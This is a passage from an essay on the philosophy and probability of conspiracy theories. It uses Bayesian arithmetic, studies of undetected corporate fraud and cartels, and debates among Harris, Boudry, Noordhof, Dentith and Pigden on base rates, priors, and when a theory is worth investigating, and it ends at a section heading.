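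Grimes's p may be too high. If a secret like PRISM had only a 5 per cent chance of coming out within six years, instead of 50 per cent, the leak rate would be about a fourteenth of his figure. A Moon hoax involving 411,000 people would still reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 27 years, so it would almost certainly have come out by now. A vaccine cover-up by 22,000 health officials, however, would take nearly 480 years to reach that chance, instead of 35. Tsapos accepts that size matters but says it is an open question how much. On these numbers, size is strong evidence against a theory that needs hundreds of thousands of informed people, weak evidence against one that needs tens of thousands, and almost no evidence against one that needs a dozen.

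### The traces a plot leaves

Investigators can also uncover a conspiracy without a leak, by finding traces it left behind. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, draws on an idea from the philosophers David Lewis and Carol Cleland that an event usually leaves many separate traces, and a small share of them may be enough to show that it happened. A burglar who wipes away his fingerprints still has to remove each of his footprints. Conspiracies involve several people and take time to plan, so they should leave more traces than a crime committed by one person.

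A conspiracy is harder to hide when it leaves more traces. As a rough illustration, if conspirators have a 90 per cent chance of erasing any one trace, they have a 59 per cent chance of erasing all of five but only a 0.5 per cent chance of erasing all of fifty. This assumes that the traces are independent, which is not the case if one office keeps all the records and a single order can have them destroyed together.

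Boudry's main example is the 9/11 attacks. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its plans, yet the CIA and the FBI had enough information between them to work out the plot beforehand. On the evening of the attacks, the director of the CIA told the president that Al-Qaeda was responsible, and investigators identified every hijacker in the following weeks. The most popular version of the "inside job" theory requires a more complicated operation, in which dozens or hundreds of people spent weeks preparing the Twin Towers for demolition. Thousands of motivated people have looked for evidence of this, but Boudry notes that they have produced no incriminating documents, phone records or confessions.

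How much this lack of evidence counts depends on how likely a search was to succeed. Suppose a real demolition plot would have had a 95 per cent chance of yielding solid evidence by now. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 20, which is strong evidence against the theory. If nobody had looked, the ratio would be close to 1. The believers Keeley describes add the investigators to the plot, but as Boudry says, this only creates more traces to hide.

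Boudry accepts that the argument has limits. Traces fade with time, and small plots leave fewer of them. He thinks, for example, that the Mafia could have had President Kennedy killed with only a few people's help. Somebody also has to look for the traces, and an authoritarian government can stop people from looking. His own example shows that investigators can have traces of a plot and still miss it, since the CIA and the FBI failed to combine their information in time. He also admits that his evidence has a selection bias, because historians know only about the conspiracies that somebody exposed.

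### Undetected corporate fraud

To get around that bias, a researcher needs cases that somebody searched thoroughly whether or not there was reason to suspect them in particular. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. Late that year an accounting scandal broke at one client, the energy company Enron, and all the others came under suspicion. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully. Journalists also looked for the next Enron, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

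Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny was unexpected, so it could not have deterred those frauds. The method rests on two assumptions: Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it. If both hold, any difference between the two groups comes from detection alone:

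share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If, for instance, investigators exposed fraud at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients and 1 in 100 other companies, they would normally be catching a third of it. The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of fraud. The best estimate, based on the two kinds of misconduct that new auditors were most likely to catch, is 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). About two-thirds of corporate fraud therefore stays hidden in normal times. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 gives an estimated total of about 10 per cent, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

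The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the difference in exposed fraud between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. This also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

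The second assumption is probably false, because even eager auditors miss some fraud. The estimate of hidden fraud is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the scrutiny caught 80 per cent of the fraud at former Andersen clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be 27 per cent instead of 33. The small number of cases is a bigger worry, since one of the two measures behind the best estimate includes only 21 frauds. These frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

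Research on cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or share out markets, also suggests that much wrongdoing stays hidden. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If a biologist marks the fish she catches, releases them, and later finds marks on 10 of the next 50, she can infer that her first catch took about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels between 1985 and 2005, some of them more than once. He concluded that the authorities discover fewer than one-fifth of cartels. The true share may be even lower, because the method relies on companies convicted at least once, and companies that have never been caught may be better at hiding.

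Cartel research also bears on Tsapos's objection to Grimes, because it shows how much can be learned from exposed cases. Harrington and Wei prove in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that discovered cartels last as long on average as all cartels do, provided that every cartel faces the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery. However, this average doesn't show how many cartels escape discovery. If 14.5 per cent of cartels end each year, the average one lasts about seven years. That could be because the authorities catch every cartel, or because each cartel faces a 10 per cent yearly risk of collapse and a 5 per cent risk of discovery. In the second case, the authorities would catch only 31 per cent of cartels if they never discovered one after it had collapsed. Similarly, the six years that PRISM stayed secret cannot show how many similar programmes ended without anyone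 finding out.

### From companies to political plots

The one-third figure for corporate fraud does not carry over directly to politics. Public companies must publish audited accounts, and lawyers can earn large fees by suing over misstatements. Government agencies can classify their records and prosecute employees who disclose them, which should make their secrets safer. But political plotters have enemies with strong reasons to expose them. Detection rates probably change over time too. *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2018) argues that access to modern communications makes covert operations more likely to be exposed.

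Political plots may also be too small for the argument from size to apply. According to the CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered*, covert action has had to stay small so that governments could plausibly deny it, although the internet now allows similar activities on a much larger scale. A good estimate of how many political plots stay hidden would need a shock like the fall of Arthur Andersen. A government's collapse might provide one if its archives then opened to everyone, because researchers could find plots nobody had suspected.

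Only hidden plots that somebody has alleged can raise the base rate. Suppose that the 12 true theories among the invented country's 2,000 are only those that investigators have proved, and that they make up a third of the real total, as with corporate fraud. The base rate would then rise from 0.6 to 1.8 per cent. If investigators had proved only one true theory in ten, it would be 6 per cent. For half of the 2,000 theories to be true, investigators must have missed nearly 99 of every 100 true ones. They probably prove a larger share of alleged plots than of plots in general, because an allegation tells them where to look, unless the label "conspiracy theory" discourages them from looking.

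## What does a low base rate tell us about one particular theory?

A low base rate makes any one conspiracy theory improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. How probable the theory is afterwards depends on the strength of that evidence. Bayes' rule, which the medical example has already used, combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a rumour that a builder secretly paid town councillors for planning permission, although auditors have found nothing wrong. A former clerk then says that she helped to hide the payments. Suppose also that 40 per cent of real plots of this kind eventually produce such a witness, and that 2 per cent of false rumours attract one too, because people sometimes lie or misremember. The clerk's testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 40 divided by 2, or 20. Its effect depends heavily on the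 prior:

| Prior | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Ratio needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% | 9,999 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% | 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% | 9 |

Someone who starts at 10 per cent should now think the rumour is probably true, while someone who starts at 0.01 per cent should still think it is almost certainly false. A few pieces of independent evidence can make up for a low prior. For someone who starts at 1 per cent, a second witness as good as the clerk raises the probability to 80 per cent. Someone who starts at 0.01 per cent needs four such witnesses, including the clerk, to get past 90 per cent.

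### Where the prior comes from

The prior depends on which other claims one compares the rumour with. In the invented country with 2,000 conspiracy theories, 0.6 per cent of all theories were true, compared with 5 per cent of the famous ones and about 0.1 per cent of the obscure ones. Evidence as good as the clerk's testimony would raise the probability that a theory is true to 11 per cent for one picked from the whole list, 51 per cent for a famous one and 2 per cent for an obscure one.

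The rumour about the council is both a conspiracy theory and an allegation of bribery. Bribery allegations are probably true more often than conspiracy theories in general, since bribery is an ordinary crime that takes only a few people. A narrower class of claims usually gives a better prior if someone has counted the cases in it, but such counts are rare.

Choosing a narrower class has the same effect as adding a piece of evidence. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 theories are true, and that 90 of the true ones and 891 of the false ones allege ordinary crimes. Among the theories that allege ordinary crimes, 90 out of 981 are true, or 9.2 per cent. Starting from the general base rate of 1 per cent and treating the allegation of an ordinary crime as evidence gives the same result. Such allegations are ten times as common among true theories as among false ones, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99,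 a probability of 9.2 per cent. Starting from the narrower class and then also treating the allegation as evidence would count the same fact twice.

It is easy to count expert opinion twice. Conspiracy theories, by definition, conflict with the recognised experts, so their base rate already reflects that conflict. Someone who starts from this base rate should not lower the odds again just because the experts disagree with the theory, but she can lower them if the experts' case against it is stronger than usual.

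### Harris's two arguments from past failures

Harris supports his general doubt with two arguments that philosophers of science first applied to scientific theories. One, which Hilary Putnam discussed, is that most past scientific theories were false, so present ones are probably false too. A common reply is that science gets closer to the truth over time, so its past failures are a poor guide to its current theories. Harris sees little reason to think that conspiracy theories have improved in this way. He concludes that a new conspiracy theory is very probably false, before anyone considers its details.

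One objection is that the silliest theories should not count against the sensible ones. Canada's supposed raccoon army, for example, has no bearing on whether a builder bribed a council. Harris replies that his argument only sets the probability before people look at the details, and that they need the details to tell a silly theory from a sensible one. This is correct, but people learn some of the details as soon as they hear what a theory alleges. They should therefore start from the general base rate but adjust it almost at once, lowering the probability for the raccoon army and raising it for the bribe.

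The other argument comes from Larry Laudan, who pointed out that many scientific theories were successful in their day but turned out to be false. He concluded that success is not a reliable sign of truth. Peter Lewis answered that success could still be a good test. If false theories greatly outnumber true ones, many false ones will pass even a good test, just as most positive results in the medical example came from healthy people.

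Harris thinks conspiracy theories are in a worse position. People usually judge them by how well they fit the evidence, and he argues that most false ones do fit, because believers can explain away whatever seems to contradict them. For example, some people who think explosives brought down the Twin Towers treat their critics as part of the cover-up. If believers can make 95 per cent of true theories and 90 per cent of false ones fit the known facts, a good fit has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 and would raise a prior of 1 per cent to less than 1.1 per cent.

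Nobody has counted how many false theories fit the evidence, so Harris supports his claim that most do with examples and by pointing to how flexible such theories are. The argument also applies only when believers can adjust a theory afterwards to fit whatever the facts turn out to be. It does not weaken the clerk's testimony, because few false rumours produce a witness like her. Harris suggests that there may have to be limits on how people reinterpret evidence, especially evidence from experts, but he does not work out what those limits are. He does not conclude that people should stop judging conspiracy theories by the evidence.

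### Weak and strong particularism

Harris uses the first argument to separate two versions of particularism. He accepts weak particularism, the view that one should judge a theory on the evidence for and against it. Strong particularism, which he attributes to Pigden and Dentith, adds a claim he rejects, that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. Pigden, for example, has called it a superstition to think that conspiracy theories as such are suspect.

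Bayes' rule is compatible with the weak version. The class determines where the odds start, and the evidence about the particular theory determines how far they move. If the base rate is low, the strong version is false. But Pigden and Dentith use the broad definition, and the strong version may well be true of the class that definition covers. Dentith (2016) argues that the supposed unlikeliness of conspiracy theories depends on how one defines "conspiracy" and "conspiracy theory".

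For this reason Thorpe and Kallestrup call the dispute, as it stands, merely verbal. Both sides are right, given what each means by "conspiracy theory". Boudry and Napolitano similarly want philosophers to drop the two labels, because they think using them conflates separate debates. Thorpe and Kallestrup try to restore a real disagreement by asking which definition best captures the ordinary concept. Their answer is the definition mentioned earlier, on which the testimony of people who know better undermines the theory. Generalism is true on that definition.

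This version of generalism does not need a base rate, but it is harder to apply than Harris's. Harris only has to find out what people with the relevant credentials say, while Thorpe and Kallestrup's definition also requires judging whether those people know better. Even knowing more is not enough if they are lying. Nixon's White House knew more about the Watergate cover-up than any reporter did, but its denials were false.

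The strength of the generalist claim also matters. Pfeifer, who uses probability to map the logical relations between the positions, notes that some theorists may want to say only that most conspiracy theories are suspicious, not all. A single good theory refutes the claim that all are suspicious but hardly affects the claim that most are.

Dentith and Pigden argue that generalism is either too weak to justify dismissal or false, and they direct this charge at modest claims like these. They use Harris as their example because he defends only an initial scepticism, which evidence can overcome, but also says his argument supports a dismissive attitude to some degree. In a separate talk, Dentith (2026) adds that generalists who want to refute particularism must first show that they have described it accurately.

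How much initial scepticism matters depends on how low the prior is. If the prior is 10 per cent, one good witness is enough to make the theory probable, so the initial doubt matters little. At 0.01 per cent, the theory stays improbable even after three such witnesses, so a prior that low is a strong reason not to believe most of the theories one hears. Dentith and Pigden are right that a low prior never makes evidence irrelevant.

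### Secretive societies and unreliable experts

In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith argues that the prior should vary with the society. People who grow up where officials often deceive the public will find a claim of deceit more plausible than people who think they live in an open society. For example, Dentith suggests that New Zealand may seem benign compared with Romania. The period matters too. Dentith says that police planted evidence more often in the 1970s, so a suspiciously convenient find in a case from that time deserves more doubt than one today.

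Harris replies that a high rate of conspiracies does not by itself mean a high rate of true conspiracy theories. A simple calculation gives some support to both Dentith and Harris. Suppose a hidden plot lies behind 1 in 100 events of some kind, and each event attracts ten rival theories, one of which is correct if there is a plot. Then 1 theory in 1,000 is true. If a hidden plot lies behind 1 in 10 such events in a more secretive country, 1 theory in 100 is true there. The prior should be ten times higher in that country, as Dentith's argument implies, but still only 1 per cent.

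A harder problem for Harris is that the experts may be unreliable. Critics point to the Soviet Union, where people with excellent credentials said what the state required. Suppose experts in an open country reject 95 per cent of false allegations and 10 per cent of true ones. Their rejection then divides the odds that a theory is true by 9.5. If frightened experts reject just as many false allegations but 90 per cent of true ones, their rejection hardly changes the odds.

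One of Harris's three replies is that bad experts in one country do not show that experts elsewhere are bad, and that people know about the Soviet failures largely because they trust historians, who are also experts. This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts all experts, but a weaker one to someone who trusts historians and distrusts an intelligence agency.

He also doubts that Soviet experts were wrong often enough to defeat the argument, since one would have to compare their false claims with everything else they said. But that comparison is too broad, because a Soviet official could be right about nearly everything and still lie whenever someone accused the state of a crime. The relevant rate is how often experts wrongly reject allegations like the one at issue.

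Harris's third reply is stronger: experts do not have to be very reliable, as long as they are the best guide available. His example is nutrition science, which is known for changing its advice. One may hesitate to believe what nutrition scientists recommend and still doubt a diet they reject, because its promoters are even less likely to be right. In the same way, one can distrust an official account without believing the rival theory. But *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* describes three cases in which a conspiracy theory had no rigorous official rival. In such cases, conflict with an official account should count as only weak evidence against the theory.

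Governments also spread conspiracy theories. Dentith cites the death of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, who was killed with VX, a nerve agent. The North Korean government said that he had died of a heart attack and that reports to the contrary were part of a conspiracy against the country. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) argues that generalists concentrate on theories from outside a society's dominant institutions, when they should focus on those from within. If most of the theories in a count come from people with little power, the base rate may be a poor guide to a government's allegation.

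### Noordhof's four features

One could look for features that mark out the worse conspiracy theories, instead of doubting the whole class. Noordhof calls his version of this idea sub-category generalism. He describes four features that make it a mistake to believe a conspiracy theory unless enough evidence outweighs them.

One is that the theory contradicts an official account that has good support from recognised experts. Noordhof's example of an official account without such support is the "dodgy dossier" that the British government used in making its case for the Iraq war. Press reports alleged at the time that parts of it came from a 12-year-old PhD thesis. He makes an exception for authoritarian states, where the government controls who counts as an expert. The philosopher Lee Basham objects that one cannot rule out such control without assuming that the government is not conspiring.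 Noordhof replies that it is hard to hide whether a country is authoritarian, and that the mere possibility of such control is no excuse for believing the theory.

The next feature is that most independent experts hold views that conflict with the theory. Experts are independent only if they formed their views fairly separately, so if one believes something only because another does, the two should not both count.

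Another feature is how believers treat evidence against the theory. Noordhof objects to believers who always adjust the theory to explain such evidence away and never test the adjustment. They may say, for instance, that the plotters destroyed the evidence of the plot, yet never look for signs that anyone did. Scientists also adjust their theories to deal with awkward results, but they then look for new predictions to test.

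The last feature is what Noordhof calls a lack of explanatory constraint. People can nearly always think of a motive for what someone did, especially if they know little about the person. A theory that makes sense of many strange facts by attributing plans to strangers is therefore less impressive than it seems. Noordhof compares this with gossip about why a friend behaved oddly. The explanation may be intriguing, but sensible people hesitate to believe it unless they know the friend well or have seen a lot of similar behaviour.

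Noordhof allows that a theory with all four features could be true. He also blames only people who are at least vaguely aware of the features. A patient whose trusted doctor tells her that drug companies are hiding the dangers of a vaccine may not be at fault for believing it.

Noordhof's view conflicts with weak particularism, which Harris thought no philosopher had disputed. Noordhof argues that disagreement with experts is both evidence against a theory and a sign that the believer may have reasoned badly, much as being very tired is a reason to distrust one's own judgement on any subject. Whether this refutes weak particularism depends on how broadly one understands "evidence for and against" a theory. Someone using Bayes' rule would take both effects into account either way.

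According to Noordhof, Dentith now accepts that some features make a theory suspicious, but uses them only to decide which theories to investigate first. In Dentith's view, people investigate a theory, find that it is false, and so learn that they should not believe it. Noordhof answers that not believing a theory is different from believing it is false, which seems right. A person who gives a theory a 10 per cent chance of being true does not believe it, and she can justify that without an investigation, though she would need one to rule the theory out.

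Noordhof does not estimate how often theories with his features are false, so the features do not yet provide a better prior. A feature lowers the odds that a theory is true only if it is more common among false theories than among true ones, and nobody has measured how much more common his four features are among false theories.

### Boudry's recipe

Boudry offers another reason for suspicion, which is that conspiracy theories are too easy to make. He gives a recipe that he says will work for any historical event:

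- Treat the official account as a cover story. If it already involves a conspiracy, say that a deeper conspiracy was behind that one.
- Look for gaps and apparent contradictions in the official account. Every account has some, and well-documented events provide more material to search.
- Find someone who benefited from the event, and name them as the culprit.
- Explain missing evidence as the result of a cover-up, and contrary evidence as something the plotters planted.
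- Accuse critics of working for the plotters or of being their dupes.

The recipe works even on proven conspiracies. For example, there is a theory that Nixon was innocent of Watergate and that his enemies staged it to remove him from office.

It also produces many rival theories about the same event. Boudry cites a 2013 Gallup poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Asked who else was involved, respondents most commonly named the Mafia and the federal government, at 13 per cent each. Others named the CIA, Cuba, Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. If any of these suspects could have planted evidence against the others, it is hard to rule any of them out.

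Boudry concludes that the existence of a popular conspiracy theory is almost no evidence of a conspiracy. Suppose 99 per cent of major events with a hidden plot behind them give rise to such theories, and 95 per cent of major events without one also do. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so someone who gave a hidden plot a 1 per cent chance before hearing any theories should still give it about 1 per cent afterwards.

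A quick way to judge the case for a theory is to ignore everything the recipe would have supplied anyway. In the council example, we would ignore the builder's profit from the permission, and also a missing file, unless councils rarely lose files. We would still count the clerk's testimony. This check does not show that a theory is false, because true theories can contain the same ingredients. Nixon did benefit from the cover-up, and his staff did hide evidence.

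### Can people spot bad theories before an investigation?

Boudry's main warning sign is that a theory can survive only if the plotters are implausibly clever and powerful. He thinks most theories develop this problem as the plot grows in the way Keeley described. The idea that Oswald acted on someone's orders requires only a few plotters at first, but believers then have to explain why the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into Kennedy's assassination, concluded that he acted alone. Defenders of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged document about a Jewish plot to rule the world, also expanded the supposed plot. When *The Times* exposed the forgery in 1921, many of them dismissed the evidence as part of a Jewish campaign.

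At the start of an investigation, Boudry says, it can be as unreasonable to reject every suggestion of a conspiracy as to jump to one. Watergate and Iran-Contra are among the cases in which authorities first rejected accounts that are now in history books. His warning sign therefore has the same limitation as Keeley's test, since it usually appears only after other people have searched. Some of Noordhof's features are easier to see early on:

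| Feature | What one has to know | Visible at the start? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts a well-supported official account | How good the support is | Only if investigators have already reported |
| Contradicts most independent experts | What experts think and how they reached their views | The conflict often is, but their independence is harder to judge |
| Believers neutralise contrary evidence | How they have responded to it over time | Rarely |
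| Lacks explanatory constraint | How much anyone knows about the supposed plotters | Usually |
| Needs ever more powerful plotters | How the theory has changed as searches failed | Only if it needs a huge plot from the beginning |

The features visible early do not narrow the class much. Every conspiracy theory, as defined here, conflicts with recognised experts, so only the strength and independence of the expert case can separate one theory from another. A lack of explanatory constraint is easy to spot, but many true suspicions also lack it at first. For example, a reporter who suspects a bribe often begins with a strange decision and a guess about why someone made it.

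The treatment of contrary evidence has a different drawback, which is that it depends on who believes the theory. Two people can accuse the same councillors of taking money, and only one of them may keep making the accusation whatever the auditors find. That person's stubbornness is a good reason to distrust his judgement, but it is little evidence of whether the councillors took the money.

An old theory is much easier to assess than a new one. Someone who first hears today that explosives brought down the Twin Towers can learn in a few minutes that experts rejected the claim long ago and that believers have explained away the lack of evidence ever since. New allegations often follow an old pattern. Boudry notes that within hours of a terrorist attack or mass shooting, people now claim that the government staged it. Earlier claims of this kind are a narrower and more useful reference class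 than conspiracy theories in general, provided we include any that proved true.

### How careful people can disagree

Two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Tsapos describes an account by Gabriel Doyle (2021) of several ways this can happen. The simplest is that they start with different priors. In Doyle's example, raising the prior for a conspiracy from 5 to 20 per cent turns a non-believer into a believer on the same evidence.

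This happens only when the evidence is moderately strong. A theory that starts at 20 per cent becomes more likely than not if the likelihood ratio is above 4, while one that starts at 5 per cent needs a ratio above 19. Any ratio between 4 and 19 will therefore divide the two people. With a ratio of 10, for instance, the first person reaches 71 per cent and the second 34 per cent.

A fourfold difference in priors is not surprising, since the defensible shares in the invented example differed by a factor of 25. People also learn their priors from different sources. Boudry accepts that someone surrounded by false claims that terrorist attacks were staged may be rational in suspecting that the latest attack was staged too.

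Doyle's second explanation for disagreement is a difference in trust. Suppose two people are considering the theory that climate scientists invented global warming, and both know that nearly all climate scientists say it is real. One thinks such agreement would have only a 5 per cent chance if the theory were true, because dishonest scientists would soon expose each other. The other puts the chance at 90 per cent. If both put the chance of this agreement at 95 per cent when warming is real, the agreement divides the first person's odds for the theory by 19 and hardly changes the second person's.

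People may also fail to think of the correct explanation. Someone who doesn't know how wind affects a large container ship might consider only two explanations, a plot and sabotage by the captain, and decide that the plot is more likely. Further evidence against sabotage by the captain would make the plot seem even more likely. The remedy is to learn about the missing explanation.

Priors can even affect what looks like evidence. Dentith discusses the passport of one of the 9/11 hijackers, which a passer-by found in the debris near the World Trade Center. The find looks too lucky to be true to someone who expects officials to plant evidence, and just lucky to someone who doesn't. Dentith argues that one cannot tell whether it was too lucky or just lucky without some assumption about how likely a conspiracy is. One can still ask how often unlikely objects survive such disasters, but few people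 have any idea.

Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, explain how a belief can survive evidence that seems to refute it. They use the theory that Princess Diana is still alive. Call that belief h, and let a be the assumption that the media report reliably. Footage of her funeral, e, shows that h and a cannot both be true, but it does not show which of them is false. A person who was already confident of h and doubtful about a can give up a and keep most of her confidence in h. If the footage matters only because it rules out the combination of h and a, her new belief in h is:

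P(h given e) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

This is equivalent to multiplying the odds of h by 1 − P(a given h), which is the chance that the media would be unreliable if Diana were alive. The effect of the same footage on three people could be very different:

| Belief that Diana is alive, before | Trust in the media if she is alive | Belief that she is alive, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
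| 90% | 30% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 31% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.05% |

Poth and Dolega conclude that protecting a belief in this way is not necessarily irrational. But the multiplier is never greater than 1, so in this model the footage cannot make anyone more confident that Diana is alive. The model therefore does not justify a believer who treats every refutation as further proof.

Repeated refutations should also weaken the belief. Suppose the first person in the table meets ten independent sources that each report Diana's death, and she gives each a 30 per cent chance of being reliable if Diana is alive. Her confidence that Diana is alive should fall from 90 to 20 per cent. She could instead suppose that a single cover-up controls all ten sources, but such a large cover-up is less likely. If she gives it a 5 per cent chance, assuming that Diana is alive, her confidence should still fall to 31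 per cent. In the regress that Keeley and Boudry describe, each larger plot that a believer assumes should therefore reduce her confidence in the theory as a whole.

Giving up an assumption to save a theory sometimes leads to a discovery. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. Poth and Dolega see the same pattern in Watergate. People who suspected the White House explained its denials by assuming a cover-up, which the tapes of Nixon's conversations later confirmed. The cover-up theory predicted evidence that people could look for and that would probably not exist if the theory were false. Poth and Dolega think belief in a conspiracy theory may be irrational when the believer fails, in the long run, to settle on a stable set of beliefs that the evidence supports.

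Strong evidence can lead two people with different priors to nearly the same conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of 5 per cent to 98 per cent and a prior of 20 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But both people have to agree that the evidence is that strong. Another statement from climate scientists will not persuade someone who thinks they are all lying. Evidence from a source that both people trust might, and so might a recording of the alleged conspirators.

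## When is a theory that is probably false worth investigating?

A theory can be worth investigating even when it is almost certainly false, because a cheap inquiry occasionally uncovers something important. But inquiries can also waste money, and a mistaken one can lead people to punish the innocent. Some arithmetic helps show when an inquiry is worth these risks.

Take the rumour that a builder bribed town councillors, before any witness has come forward. Suppose the council's chief lawyer gives it a 1 per cent chance of being true. She could ignore it, or she could act on it by halting the building work and suspending the councillors. She could also pay an accountant to go through the records first, and act only if he reports signs of bribery. Her choice depends on six numbers, all of them invented:

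| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Probability that the theory is true | 1% |
| B | Gain from acting if it is true | 1,000 |
| L | Loss from acting if it is false | 100 |
| s | Share of true theories that the check detects | 80% |
| f | False positive rate of the check | 5% |
| c | Cost of the check | 2 |

The units could be thousands of pounds, with damage to reputations and public trust converted as well as she can manage.

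### The value of a check

If the lawyer acted without checking, she would have a 1 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 100. That is an average loss of 89, so without a check she would do nothing.

With the check, she acts only on a positive result. There is a 0.8 per cent chance that the rumour is true and the accountant detects it, which is worth 0.008 × 1,000 = 8 on average. There is a 4.95 per cent chance that the rumour is false and he reports bribery anyway, which costs 0.0495 × 100 = 4.95. The difference is 3.05, and after paying 2 for the check she is ahead by about 1. For anyone who would otherwise do nothing, the general rule is:

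value of the check = max(0, p·s·B − (1 − p)·f·L) − c

The "max" is there because she can ignore a positive result if acting on it would lose more than it gained on average.

Now suppose the accountant is careless and f is 10 per cent. False positives then lose her 9.9 on average, which is more than the 8 she gains from true ones. She would do better to ignore his report, so the check cannot change what she does. It would be worth nothing even if it were free, and she loses the 2 she paid for it.

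Accuracy can therefore matter more than price. An accountant who charged 5 but had a false positive rate of 1 per cent would leave her about 2 better off on average after the fee, twice the gain from the first accountant, who charges less than half as much. The most she should pay for any check is 10, the average gain from a perfect one before its fee.

Acting on the rumour gains ten times as much if it is true as it loses if it is false, so acting is worthwhile on average once the probability that it is true exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A positive result from the first accountant raises the probability from 1 to 14 per cent, while one from the careless accountant raises it only to 7.5 per cent. So the lawyer can be right to act on a rumour that is probably false. A 14 per cent chance of guilt would be far too low to convict anyone, because a wrongful conviction does much more harm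 than a temporary suspension, and L would therefore be much higher.

She could also order a second check before acting. If it costs the same, is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, acting only after two positive results is worth about 4, compared with 1 for a single check. With careless checks, the same plan is worth about 3, although relying on one alone loses 2. A first check too weak to justify suspending anybody can therefore still be useful for deciding whether to investigate further.

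The value also depends on p, and not in the way one might expect. With the first accountant and no second check, the results are:

| Probability that the rumour is true | Best choice without a check | Value of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Do nothing | −2 |
| 0.6% | Do nothing | −2 |
| 1% | Do nothing | +1 |
| 5% | Do nothing | +33 |
| 20% | Act | +34 |
| 50% | Act | −2 |

The 0.1, 0.6 and 5 per cent rows match the shares of true theories among obscure theories, all theories and famous theories, respectively, in the invented country. The choice of reference class can therefore determine whether a check is worthwhile. At 50 per cent, the check is worthless because the lawyer would act even after a negative result, which would still leave a 17 per cent chance of bribery. With these numbers, the check is worthwhile only if p is between about 0.9 and 31 per cent.

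In the 20 per cent row she would act without a check, so a check is valuable because it would stop her when the rumour is false. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a decision of this kind. Pigden points out in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited* that British policy rested partly on the false theory that Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons of mass destruction from United Nations inspectors, which is a conspiracy theory in his broad sense of the term. A government ready to go to war over such a claim has a great deal to gain from a check that might show the claim is false.

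### Where the rule comes from

The idea that a choice depends on stakes as well as probabilities is much older than the debate about conspiracy theories. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. A photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday should consider how likely fine weather is, how much he would gain from the trip if it is fine, and how much he would lose if it rains.

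*On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), by the statistician I. J. Good, contains the best-known result about the value of evidence. Good proved that if evidence takes no money, time or effort to get, someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at it before choosing. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note that was still unpublished when he died in 1930.

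The council example shows why the theorem holds. Each entry below is a possible result's contribution to the lawyer's average gain:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | +3.05 | −92.05 | −89 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the evidence, she has to choose one row, and the better total is 0. With the evidence, she can choose the better entry in each column, for a total of 3.05 + 0 = 3.05. Choosing column by column can never give less than choosing a whole row. It gives the same amount only if one row is at least as good in every column, in which case the evidence could not have improved her choice.

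Good assumed that the evidence was free. A year earlier, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard had calculated how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to remove its uncertainty. Evidence is worth buying if it costs less than the value it adds to the decision.

A historian may want to know who killed a king even though nobody can act on the answer. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, distinguishes the epistemic value of evidence from its practical value. Someone who values the truth for its own sake can count the epistemic value as a further benefit of investigating. But a council spending public money on an inquiry usually needs a practical reason.

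### The case for investigating

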